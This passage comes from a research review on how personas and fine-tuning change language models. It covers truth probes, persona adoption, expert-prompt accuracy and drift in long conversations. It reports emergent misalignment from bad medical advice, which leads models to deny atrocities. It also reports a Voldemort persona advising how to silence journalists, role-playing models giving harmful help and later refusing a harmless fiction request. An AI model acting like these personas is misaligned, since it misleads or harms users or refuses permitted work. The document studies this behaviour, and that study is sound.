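For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in general. They trained a model on bad medical advice, then tested it on false statements about other subjects, such as denials of historical atrocities.

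### What the model says and what it represents

These are the main results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Lift towards truth | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training into misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning made the model speak very convincingly in character but barely changed how it represented the character's false beliefs. Those beliefs scored 0.43 after training, compared with 0.86 for true statements the persona would accept. Prompts and biographical facts also had little effect. On a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the three kinds of training ranked in the same order, with lifts of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

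The fine-tuned Darwin usually backed down in character when challenged. When asked whether he was sure about the aether, he replied, "I confess I am no physicist," and said the question was beyond his competence. The prompt describes Darwin as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, which could explain this reply. Modesty alone doesn't explain why the fine-tuned personas defended true statements 65% of the time but their own false beliefs only 14% of the time, since it would affect both. The model must also have been responding to some difference between the two kinds of statement, and the obvious candidate is whether they are true.

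Open Character Training went further by making the personas defend their false beliefs, while they defended other false statements only 13.5% of the time. It also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The researchers tested the model with the persona's system prompt in place, so we don't know from these results whether it would also deny those facts out of character.

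Misalignment moved the probe scores most, but its lead over character training is smaller than it appears in the table, which compares misalignment at layer 56 (0.28) with character training at layer 30 (0.12). At layer 56, measured against control statements that were also false, the shifts were about −0.03 for fine-tuning, 0.20 for character training and 0.27 for misalignment. The misalignment figures also cover only the two subjects where the scores moved most, denying atrocities and praising the people who committed them. For the other six kinds of misaligned statement, such as conspiracy theories and endorsements of crime, the increase was between 0.03 and 0.16. Misalignment therefore changes a model's representation of truth more than character training does, but only for some subjects.

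The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between misalignment and ordinary fine-tuning. In one check, the researchers trained two copies of Llama on 7,049 examples each, one on answers by Ada Lovelace and the other on bad medical advice. The Lovelace model had a lift of 0.17 and defended its false claims 3% of the time, compared with 0.44 and 46% for the misaligned model.

Personas had some effect on the probe scores even when the lift was small. Fine-tuning lowered the raw scores of nearly all kinds of statement, but it lowered falsehoods that the persona accepted by only 0.07, compared with 1.67 for those it rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues call this selective protection. It isn't entirely specific to the persona. When they gave Llama biographical facts about the right person, the protection was 0.88 on the raw scale, and when they shuffled in facts from other people's lives,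 it was still 0.67. Any text about historical lives may somewhat raise the model's scores for old beliefs.

### What a truth probe might be measuring

A probe finds whatever best separates true statements from false ones in its training set, which might not be truth. True statements also tend to be more plausible and more likely to appear in print. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track a property like these. It was trained on simple facts, such as which language people speak in a given city, whereas a discarded scientific theory, though false, once appeared in respectable books. Even before fine-tuning, the probe scored the personas' false beliefs at about 0.38, well above the average for ordinary false statements.

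The choice of layer also matters. The researchers trained their probes on plain text but applied them to text formatted as a conversation. In that format, the Llama probe worked at layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. This is a good reason to trust the layer 56 results over the figure of 0.12 for character training.

Training can also change how a model encodes truth, so an old probe may no longer fit. The researchers therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. For character training, the measured shift depends a lot on which probe is used. At layer 56, it was 0.20 with the new probes, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original probe after the researchers reset its scale for the trained model. All three values are positive, so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size.

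Two further results make it more likely that the probe measures something relevant. Among the fine-tuned personas, the model defended statements with higher probe scores more often, with the rate rising from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. The researchers also trained a separate probe to tell falsehoods that the persona would accept from those it would reject. This probe was right 95% of the time, and its weights were almost unrelated to those of the truth probe, so Llama appears to encode whether Darwin would accept a claim separately from whether the claim is true. Some of that accuracy may come from differences in wording, since a language model wrote the two sets of statements from different instructions.

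The link between probe scores and behaviour does not hold for the misaligned models. They defended false statements at high rates on every subject, including harmless ones where the probe scores had hardly moved, so this behaviour must also have another cause.

### Four Voldemorts

A persona can also change what a model is willing to do. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, measure two things on scales from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth is how fully a model identifies as the character and how firmly it keeps this up when asked to stop. Value drift is how far the persona makes it more willing to give harmful help or express harmful views. The researchers turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways:

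| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that takes effect only with a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version made with examples refused to help, while the version with a system prompt recommended turning the public against them. Across all the models and characters tested, value drift was never high when adoption was shallow, and it was often low even when adoption was deep.

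Small changes to the system prompt had a large effect on value drift. "You are Lord Voldemort" alone produced an adoption depth of 0.85 but a value drift of only 0.18. Prompts that also told the model to stay in character raised the drift to between 0.56 and 0.66. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached an adoption depth of 0.96 as Voldemort, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35, mostly because Claude kept presenting itself as an assistant.

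A model playing Marie Curie adopted her identity deeply and scored near zero on value drift. But five of the six components of that score measure harmful behaviour, so it would stay near zero even if the model had taken on all of Curie's values.

Berczi and colleagues found that a system prompt produced a deeper persona than fine-tuning, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues found that fine-tuning produced a more convincing worldview. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. A model can insist under any pressure that it is Voldemort and still give generic answers about the nature of truth, one of the subjects Sturgeon and colleagues asked their personas about.

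Most of the Personascope scores use only eight samples per question, and some depend heavily on how the question is phrased. The tag-activated Voldemorts and similar personas acknowledged playing a role 95% of the time when asked leading questions, but only 45% of the time when asked open ones. The published scores use the open questions.

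## Does an expert persona change accuracy on questions with known answers?

A model told "You are an expert in biology" can stay in character by answering correctly, whereas a model playing a medieval physician has to give false answers. If an expert persona still lowers accuracy, the role's beliefs can't be the reason.

Many users expect that calling a model an expert will make it answer like one. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) dates this practice to shortly after ChatGPT's release, and cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommended starting prompts with "Act as a" and a role.

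### Why early role prompts looked so good

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 12 sets of reasoning questions, and giving it a role to play improved its score on 10 of them. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 84.2%. Without a role, ChatGPT answered "saznln" instead of "sann" for the names Williams, Reza, Ashton and Lillian.

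A role raised scores most, by between 29 and 60 percentage points, on the three tasks where ChatGPT didn't show its working unless prompted (last letters, coin flips and tracking shuffled objects). It changed the score by less than 3 points on seven of the other nine tasks. The role therefore seems to have worked mainly as a cue to reason step by step. Telling ChatGPT to think step by step worked better than a role on two of those three tasks.

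A persona helps less when the model already works through the problem without one. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, found that a persona raised GPT-4's score on the last letters task from 19.8% to 92.8%. Llama 3 8B scored 86.4% without a persona and 86.1% with one, and the persona lowered its accuracy on seven of 12 datasets.

Kim and colleagues also checked which individual answers changed. On AQuA, a persona corrected 15.75% of the answers and made another 13.78% wrong. These percentages fit a test of 254 questions, with 40 answers corrected and 35 made wrong. If each of these changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. The persona therefore changed whether almost a third of the answers were correct, but didn't clearly make the model better or worse at algebra.

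### No reliable gain from 162 roles

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested nine open models on 2,410 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 162 roles, from lawyer to mother. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role, and some reduced it. Roles that matched the subject of the question, such as a lawyer for a law question, beat mismatched ones by only about 0.4 percentage points.

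Zheng and colleagues could usually find some role that produced the right answer to a given question, so choosing the best role for each question after the fact raised accuracy considerably. This doesn't show that the roles supplied useful expertise, because some could have produced the right answer by luck. Suppose a model gets a question wrong, and each role independently has a 2% chance of correcting the answer by luck. With 162 roles, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁶², or about 96%. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, most of their methods did little better than picking one at random.

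Some of their prompts told the model whom it was talking to instead of giving it a persona, and these did slightly better. But describing the user can also lower accuracy. In *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), unrelated descriptions of the user cut Claude 3 Sonnet's score on biomedical questions from 40% to 18%.

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) uses paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as control personas to estimate how much of a persona's effect comes from wording alone. The paraphrases all describe the same role, so differences between their scores show how sensitive the model is to wording. We can attribute an expert persona's effect to its expertise only if that effect is larger than these differences.

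### What an expert persona ought to do

Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked what effect personas should have, then tested nine open models against that standard on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions. They used three measures:

- **Expertise advantage** is accuracy with an expert persona minus accuracy with no persona. It should be zero or higher.
- **Robustness** is the same difference for the worst of a set of irrelevant personas, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green." It should be zero.
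- **Fidelity** is how well the order of the scores matches the order one would expect from the personas. It should be positive.

Suppose a model scores 70% on geometry with no persona, 71% as a geometry expert, 72% as an algebra expert and 68% as a historian. With various names, it scores between 66% and 71%. Its expertise advantage is 1 point and its robustness is −4. For fidelity, the researchers use Kendall's τ:

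τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) ÷ all pairs

The expected order is historian, algebra expert, geometry expert. Two of the three pairs are in this order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

The expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best when another model wrote a fairly specific persona for each question, such as "expert in ancient history". It improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on 11% when the personas were very narrow, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation.

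Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or favourite colour, had a significant effect on between 14% and 59% of tasks, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. The low end could be due to chance, because the measure is based on the worst persona. If each of six colours has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful by accident, up to 14% of tasks would show an effect. The high end is well above that, and a regression over all the irrelevant personas also found a significant loss.

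Fidelity was weak. Each step up in education, from uneducated to graduate, added an average of 0.7 points of accuracy. Each step towards a more specialised expert added 0.8, and each step closer to the subject of the question added only 0.2. A model told that it is an expert in the right field does slightly better than one told that it is an expert in the wrong field, but the gap is far smaller than it would be between two such people.

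Basil and colleagues (2025) and other researchers found that personas had small or uneven effects on benchmark accuracy, according to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026). That paper and *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) examine open-ended answers instead.

### Losses on MMLU, gains in style

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue that the results conflict because personas help with some kinds of task and hurt with others. They tested six models with 12 personas. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician or a humanities scholar, and four were defined by behaviour, such as a safety monitor. Each persona had versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). The shortest mathematician persona was "You are a mathematician."

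On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so sampling error can't explain these drops. The figures seem to be for Qwen2.5 7B alone, since no other model with published scores got above 68.4% without a persona. Most of the loss came with the first five tokens, so the length of the prompt can't be the main cause.

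A separate set of results compares five of the models. Two of them are reasoning-distilled, meaning they were trained on reasoning generated by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The matched persona is the one the researchers chose for the question's subject.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | Empty system prompt | Matched persona | Average of 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | – | 58.4% | 58.4% |
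| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |

All five models lost accuracy, but by very different amounts. Some of Llama's loss came from removing its default system prompt, since an empty prompt alone lowered its accuracy by 4.4 points. For most of these models, "no persona" means the default persona. For example, Qwen's default prompt describes it as a helpful assistant.

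To measure the quality of written answers, Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, which has ten two-part questions in each of eight categories. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored the answers from 1 to 10. These are the changes with a matched persona:

| Category | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Roleplay | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
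| Extracting information | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
| Science and engineering (STEM) | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
| Maths | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to better format and tone. In one example, Qwen had to draft an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report. With the writer persona, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points to comment on, and the score rose from 7 to 9.

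A persona also made models more likely to refuse harmful requests. The longest safety monitor persona raised Qwen's refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get round safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. Its prompt includes an instruction to keep firm boundaries against harmful content, so part of the gain probably comes from that instruction rather than the expert role.

### Two dice and a mathematician

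One MT-Bench maths problem is to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. There are 36 equally likely outcomes, and only a double one gives a total below 3, so the answer is 35/36, or about 97%. Mistral gave this answer without a persona and scored 9. With a mathematician persona, it scored 1.5. It also counted the outcomes below 3, but got "3 + 6 = 9" of them, which would make the probability 27/36, or 75%.

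Mistral chose the right method in both answers but miscounted in the second, even though the longer versions of the mathematician persona told it to double-check every calculation. The example shows that a persona can come with a worse answer, but it doesn't show a model failing to recall a fact.

Mistral seems to have been a poor judge of such answers. When it scored its own answers to a separate set of questions, it preferred those written with the maths persona in 68 of 100 comparisons. But on MT-Bench, the independent judge's maths score for Mistral fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with the same persona. Hu and colleagues think Mistral favoured longer, step-by-step answers whether or not they were right. Users may make the same mistake, which would help explain why expert prompts remain popular.

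### Does following instructions crowd out recall?

Hu and colleagues explain their results by what a model learns in each of the two main stages of training. It learns most of its facts in pretraining, and learns tone, format and refusal in instruction tuning. They suggest that a persona prompt puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which strengthens the habits learned in instruction tuning but interferes with recalling facts learned in pretraining.

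The best evidence for this is that the models that respond most strongly to system prompts also showed the largest effects. Hu and colleagues rank Llama as the most responsive, followed by Qwen and then Mistral. With a matched persona, Llama lost 22.1 points on MMLU, Qwen lost 2.7 and Mistral lost 1.4. Their average refusal rates rose by 9.1, 7.0 and 1.9 points, respectively.

Llama's loss is hard to explain as poor recall, though. Its accuracy on the social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, and a model that had forgotten everything would still get about 25% by guessing. The researchers scored MMLU by checking which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, so the persona may have pushed Llama towards a particular letter. With the same persona, Llama still scored 68.0% on the miscellaneous questions.

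Qwen's results with matched personas are hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' other finding that expert personas lowered accuracy in all four subject groups. Qwen scored 68.3% on science and 63.6% on humanities, the same as without a persona. Its entire drop in accuracy came from social science and miscellaneous questions, for which the researchers had no subject expert and used a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" instead.

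The reasoning-distilled models were an exception only for some kinds of written answer. Both lost accuracy on MMLU, one of them by 18 points, but averaged over the two, every persona raised MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and STEM, whatever the persona's field. Hu and colleagues think that any long, structured prompt triggers the reasoning habits these models acquired in their last stage of training, which concentrated on those subjects. This fits a broader version of their account, in which a persona amplifies whatever the latest training reinforced.

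The rise in STEM for Qwen and Llama is also less of an exception than it seems, because it occurred on MT-Bench and not on MMLU, and an MT-Bench judge may prefer a well-organised scientific explanation even if it contains no more correct facts. However, the same reasoning would predict a rise in humanities, where scores fell. Hu and colleagues explain the loss in maths by classing logical reasoning as an ability from pretraining, but they explain the gain in the reasoning category by classing it as a matter of structure. Sorting the categories after seeing the results makes it possible to explain almost any pattern. A better test would grade the facts and the format of the same answers separately.

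Mistral's results contradict the account more directly. Its scores fell in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and roleplay, while its MMLU score barely changed. If personas strengthened style at the expense of recall, we would expect the writing and roleplay scores to rise and the MMLU score to fall.

The MT-Bench changes are also uncertain because each category has only ten questions. If the published margins are standard errors and the two runs are independent, Qwen's rise of 0.60 in STEM has a standard error of about 0.4, and its fall of 0.65 in coding has a standard error of about 1.2. Almost all the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones. Hu and colleagues nevertheless trained an adapter that applies persona behaviour only to some queries.

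Other teams' results don't support the idea that expert personas generally impair recall either. If they did, accuracy should fall more in history than in physics, where many questions require calculation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the opposite in all nine models they tested. Where expert personas changed accuracy, they raised it in history and lowered it in physics and engineering.

### Large gains and how to read them

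Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent results for expert personas in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, on seven benchmarks. They told each model that it was an expert in some role and should use that expertise to think step by step. This prompt beat both a plain prompt and a step-by-step prompt without a role in about two-thirds of cases.

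That success rate is about what we would expect if roles made no difference. For most of the models, Khan and colleagues tried two roles in three positions in the prompt, and compared the best of those six results with the better of two from prompts without a role. If all eight prompts were equally good, one with a role would score highest 75% of the time. They ran no significance tests, and caution against reading much into small gains.

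Some gains were too large to be luck. Gemma 3 12B's score on AQuA rose from 23.2% to 67.3% with a role, the biggest improvement in the study. Without a role, the model scored close to chance on AQuA's five-option questions but over 85% on GSM8K's school maths problems, so it could clearly do maths. A program extracted the answer from each reply, usually by taking the first thing that resembled one, such as a capital letter from A to E. The role probably led Gemma to state its answer in a form that the program could read.

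The same caution applies to the largest losses. On OpenBookQA, a test of science facts and common sense, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 85.4% with a plain prompt to 51.4% with a role and step-by-step thinking. But accuracy was even lower, at 32.8%, with step-by-step thinking and no role, so the role can't have caused the loss.

Khan and colleagues also gave six of the models a role without asking for step-by-step thinking, which is a cleaner test. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, all six improved by 0.8 to 4.5 points. On OpenBookQA, four of the six got worse. The TriviaQA gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the role and position that had already done best for each model. Even so, the gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that expert personas reliably damage recall.

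Unsuitable roles did much more harm, especially on algebra. GPT-4o mini scored 20.1% on AQuA as a poet, compared with 78.7% in its best expert role. On TriviaQA, the poet role lowered its score by less than 3 points. Khan and colleagues conclude that models struggle with irrelevant or conflicting expertise. But Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9% on AQuA as a poet, below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the scoring program often failed to extract an answer. A model that replies to an algebra problem in verse may be playing the role well and may even have the right answer, but a program that checks for an option letter would mark the reply wrong.

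## What does a persona change in open-ended tasks and long conversations?

Most requests to a chatbot are open-ended, so a program can't score the reply by extracting an option letter. Someone who asks for a clinical guideline or a piece of code wants an answer that is correct, detailed enough to use and in the format they specified. A persona can improve one of these qualities and harm another. The model can also gradually stop following the persona during a long conversation, so its early replies may be a poor guide to later ones.

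### The same request with and without a role

For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues collected real conversations in which a user gave a chatbot a role and then a task. They rewrote each request in two versions that differed only in whether they included the role. For example, one version of a request for Python code to predict sepsis asked the model to approach the problem "as a data scientist", and the other left those words out. The researchers discarded tasks that depended on the role, and versions without the role that still hinted at it. They gave about 1,340 pairs to each of eight models.

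To score both answers by the same standard, a language model read only the version without the role and wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions for each quality that mattered to the task. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, then applied the same checklist to both answers:

score = 1 + 4 × (questions passed ÷ questions that apply).

An answer that passes every question scores 5, and one that passes none scores 1. Five of the qualities allow a comparison between the two versions:

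- **Non-fabrication** means not asserting specific details, such as statistics, citations or named institutions, that nothing in the conversation supports.
- **Domain correctness** means getting technical claims, rules and calculations right.
- **Expert depth** means setting priorities and dealing with trade-offs and unusual cases as a specialist would.
- **Procedural fidelity** means delivering a complete, usable product instead of an outline.
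- **Task consistency** means sticking to earlier claims and decisions in later turns.

The judge looked nothing up. A true statistic could therefore count against an answer's non-fabrication score just as an invented one would.

To test instruction following, the researchers added the same one to three constraints to both versions, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a fixed phrase. A program checked the answers using the rules of IFEval, a widely used benchmark, and an answer passed only if it obeyed all its constraints. The researchers then continued each conversation for up to five turns with a simulated user. Only the first answers are directly comparable, because the simulated user's later messages depend on what the model has already written.

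In one pair of responses, the task was to write a brief emergency guideline for acute heart failure, without commas and with the title in double angle brackets. Without a role, the model followed these instructions but gave generic advice, such as monitoring kidney function. When assigned the role of a cardiologist, it gave more expert advice, but it put the title in the wrong format and cited a made-up reference. Its score for general reliability was 3.4 with the role, down from 5.0 without it.

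### More depth, less obedience

These are the changes that a role produced, in percentage points:

| Model | Instruction following | Non-fabrication | Domain correctness | Expert depth | Procedural fidelity | Task consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.53 | −2.45 | +6.13 | +19.81 | +13.74 | +6.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −26.95 | −1.60 | +6.63 | +18.45 | +12.50 | +6.13 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −27.06 | +0.05 | +8.04 | +19.61 | +12.51 | +5.94 |
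| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.93 | −0.67 | +9.07 | +19.27 | +16.08 | +7.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.06 | +0.91 | +4.53 | +7.70 | +10.24 | +4.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −16.97 | −0.95 | −4.61 | −0.22 | −4.70 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.29 | −1.59 | +1.58 | +10.54 | +3.85 | +2.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.14 | −0.84 | +0.46 | +1.02 | +3.83 | −4.80 |

The columns aren't quite comparable. Checklist scores run from 1 to 5, a range of four points, but Ji and colleagues divided the changes by five to get percentages. If the changes are expressed as shares of checklist questions passed, all except those in instruction following are a quarter larger. Qwen3.5-4B's gain in expert depth becomes about 25 percentage points, and its loss in non-fabrication about 3.

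On either scale, roles harmed instruction following most, lowering it by 17 to 30 points in every model. No judge was involved in scoring it, so a judge's preferences can't explain the drop. Roles also made answers longer, but that doesn't explain the drop either, since adjusting for length only moved the odds ratio for obeying a constraint from 0.124 to 0.127, where 1 would mean that the role had no effect.

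Models in a role mostly broke constraints that apply to the whole text, such as forbidden words and length limits. They did better with constraints on the outer form, such as titles, so the cardiologist's faulty title is not a typical failure. In a more typical one, a user asked for a regular expression (a search pattern for text) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, with no commas anywhere in the response. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. As an analyst, it added an introduction, an explanation and a note that the pattern contained no commas "as per your instruction", and this added text contained four commas.

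Some of the gain in depth may come from breaking the formal constraints. An answer that exceeds a limit of eight sentences has more room for expert detail, and it lost no points for its length because the checklists left out these constraints. Among Qwen answers of similar length, the gain in expert depth was about half as large (0.46 instead of 0.97 on the five-point scale) and the gain in procedural fidelity was two-thirds smaller, though both remained statistically significant. Comparing only pairs in which both answers met their constraints would show how much of the remaining gain is due to expertise.

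Giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a role made it follow instructions less well, with no gain to offset this. Its expert depth didn't change, and its domain correctness and procedural fidelity fell.

### Did the role make answers less true?

Non-fabrication scores changed very little, by between −2.45 and +0.91 points, but direct comparisons seem to show a larger loss. For six of the models, the judge also read the answers with and without a role side by side, in both orders, and chose the better one on each quality. On non-fabrication, it chose the answer with a role in only 22.4% to 35.7% of comparisons.

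But a win rate measures how often one answer is better, not by how much. For example, a role raised Llama's expert depth score by a negligible 0.05 points out of 5, yet the judge preferred its in-role answers for depth 65.8% of the time. Average non-fabrication scores were between 4.5 and 4.9 with or without a role, so one extra unsupported figure could easily decide a comparison. The direct comparisons are therefore some evidence that roles increase unsupported detail, but they don't show that the increase is large.

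The measured loss was larger with other judges. Ji and colleagues had four models score 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B. The drop in non-fabrication was 0.02 when the same Qwen model judged its own answers, 0.05 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, 0.16 with GPT-5.4 and 0.20 with Claude Opus 4.8. The small changes in the table may partly reflect a lenient judge, though even a drop of 0.20 amounts to only 5% of the checklist questions.

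The unsupported details seem to come with the extra length, since the loss disappeared among Qwen answers of similar length. This suggests that a role adds opportunities for invention without making each sentence less reliable. That doesn't help users much, because the role itself makes the answers longer. In the paper's most extreme case, the prompt requested a detailed medical case study. Without a role, the model refused and scored a perfect 5.0 for non-fabrication. As a medical researcher, it wrote the study, later added an invented citation and the signature of an invented department head, and scored 2.6. The measure partly rewards saying less, because it gives full marks to a refusal.

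Domain correctness, the closest of these measures to factual accuracy, rose in seven of the eight models, though the rises for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. The result also depends on which model judges the answers. On the 200 shared pairs, a role slightly improved correctness when Qwen or Gemini was the judge (by 0.08 and 0.02) but slightly reduced it when GPT-5.4 or Claude was (by 0.07 and 0.15). Even the increase under Qwen was far below the 0.45 under the same judge on the full set, so the 200 pairs may not be typical. These results don't establish whether a role makes open-ended answers more or less correct.

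*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues) found that telling a model it was an expert in the field barely changed its accuracy on open-ended questions. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The expert role raised expert depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy was 4.054 without the role and 4.052 with it. When a search program and a second model picked a more specialised role for each question, depth rose to 3.92 but accuracy fell slightly to 4.005.

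Whether a specialised role helped depended on the type of question. On requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain, the specialised roles scored slightly higher than no role, averaged over all qualities (4.40 to 4.38). On requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, answers written without a role scored higher (4.44 to 4.32). Xiao and colleagues think that people seeking advice benefit from an expert's caution and structure, while people seeking an explanation mostly need plain language.

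### A hundred rounds in character

Both of these experiments used short exchanges. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stay in a role over a long conversation. They told seven models to play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the spaceship computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. Each conversation ran for about 100 rounds, with one user message and one reply per round.

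In character-centred conversations, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, work and opinions. In the other kind, task-oriented conversations, the user asked questions that real people had asked chatbots, such as how to make shortbread or plan four days in Lyon.

Asking test questions during a conversation would change its course, so the researchers recorded each conversation first. They then cut it off at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to after the last. They put each partial conversation before every test question, as if the user had asked the question at that point. A model playing Lestat, for example, answered the same question after no conversation, after about 11 rounds, after about 22, and so on.

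Persona adherence declined in both interviews and task-oriented conversations. A judge model scored the characters' lines for knowledge of their own background, style and staying in character. In interviews, the scores were significantly below their starting level only in the final rounds. In task-oriented conversations, they had dropped by round 7 and did not recover. The conversations fit well within the models' context windows, so the role description was still in their input.

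As the conversations went on, the models answered less like their characters and more like the default assistant. Their answers to a personality test moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers the same model gave without a role. A program also searched for word patterns that distinguish in-role answers from ordinary ones, such as "Gaston" together with "fights" for the boastful hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*. It found 41% fewer of these patterns in the last round than at the start (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%).

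Larger models stayed in their roles better. The researchers sorted the models into three size classes and measured how often a judge preferred each model's answers to questions about its character over reference answers. This rate fell over the conversation, but the drop was about 18 percentage points smaller with each step up in size. However, the top class contains only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which differs from the other models in more than size, and even Gemini's adherence to its role declined significantly.

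### Does obedience return as the role fades?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that staying in character trades off against following instructions. At the start of interviews, models with a persona did worse than models without one on general tasks, such as converting a decimal number to binary. This gap closed as the interviews went on and the models drifted out of character. In task-oriented conversations, where they drifted sooner, answers to general tasks were also better at first, which fits a trade-off. These answers later got worse, but so did those of models without a persona, so the persona can't be the only cause.

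The evidence for this recovery is weaker than the paper's overall figure for judge reliability suggests. One of the researchers rated 250 items to check the judge, and their agreement gave a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But kappa was 0.96 for spotting refusals and only 0.12 for general tasks, where the judge and the researcher chose the same answer for 58% of 50 items, which is not clearly better than chance. The researchers explain that both answers were often equally good. Random errors of this kind would tend to hide a difference, but a consistent bias against theatrical answers could create one.

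A second test, IFBench, uses a program instead of a judge to check whether answers meet constraints, such as using four different coordinating conjunctions. Models in a role generally scored lower on it than models without one, which agrees with the result of Ji and colleagues. But in most rounds their scores did not differ significantly from those at the start. The two groups' scores converged in long task-oriented conversations, but only because the models without a role got worse. IFBench therefore supports the claim that a role makes models follow instructions less well, but not that they improve as the role fades.

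Each step up in model size class also narrowed the gap by 8.9 percentage points on general tasks and by 1.5 on IFBench, though the gap remained significant for Gemini.

Returning to the default assistant had mixed effects on safety. At first, models in a role answered harmful questions more often than usual. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, initially discussed how to hurt someone but refused after 102 rounds of interview. It also became too cautious. Playing Mary Sibley, a witch, it at first described how to stage a massacre for a television show, but by the end it refused.

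### Why task-oriented talk wears a role down

One explanation for persona drift is that the role description becomes a smaller part of the model's input as a conversation grows, so the model may attend to it less. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work that found models drifting from their instructions within as few as eight rounds and proposed this explanation.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that roles faded much faster in task-oriented conversations than in other conversations with the same amount of text. Dilution alone would weaken a role about equally in both, so what the user asks for must also matter.

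Lu and colleagues, who located the default assistant persona in the internal activity of three open models, found a likely reason. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with models that had no assigned role. Emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about AI moved the models away from the assistant persona, while technical questions, how-to requests and well-defined tasks kept them close to it. A request for a shortbread recipe belongs to the second group. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how much that changed from the previous reply.

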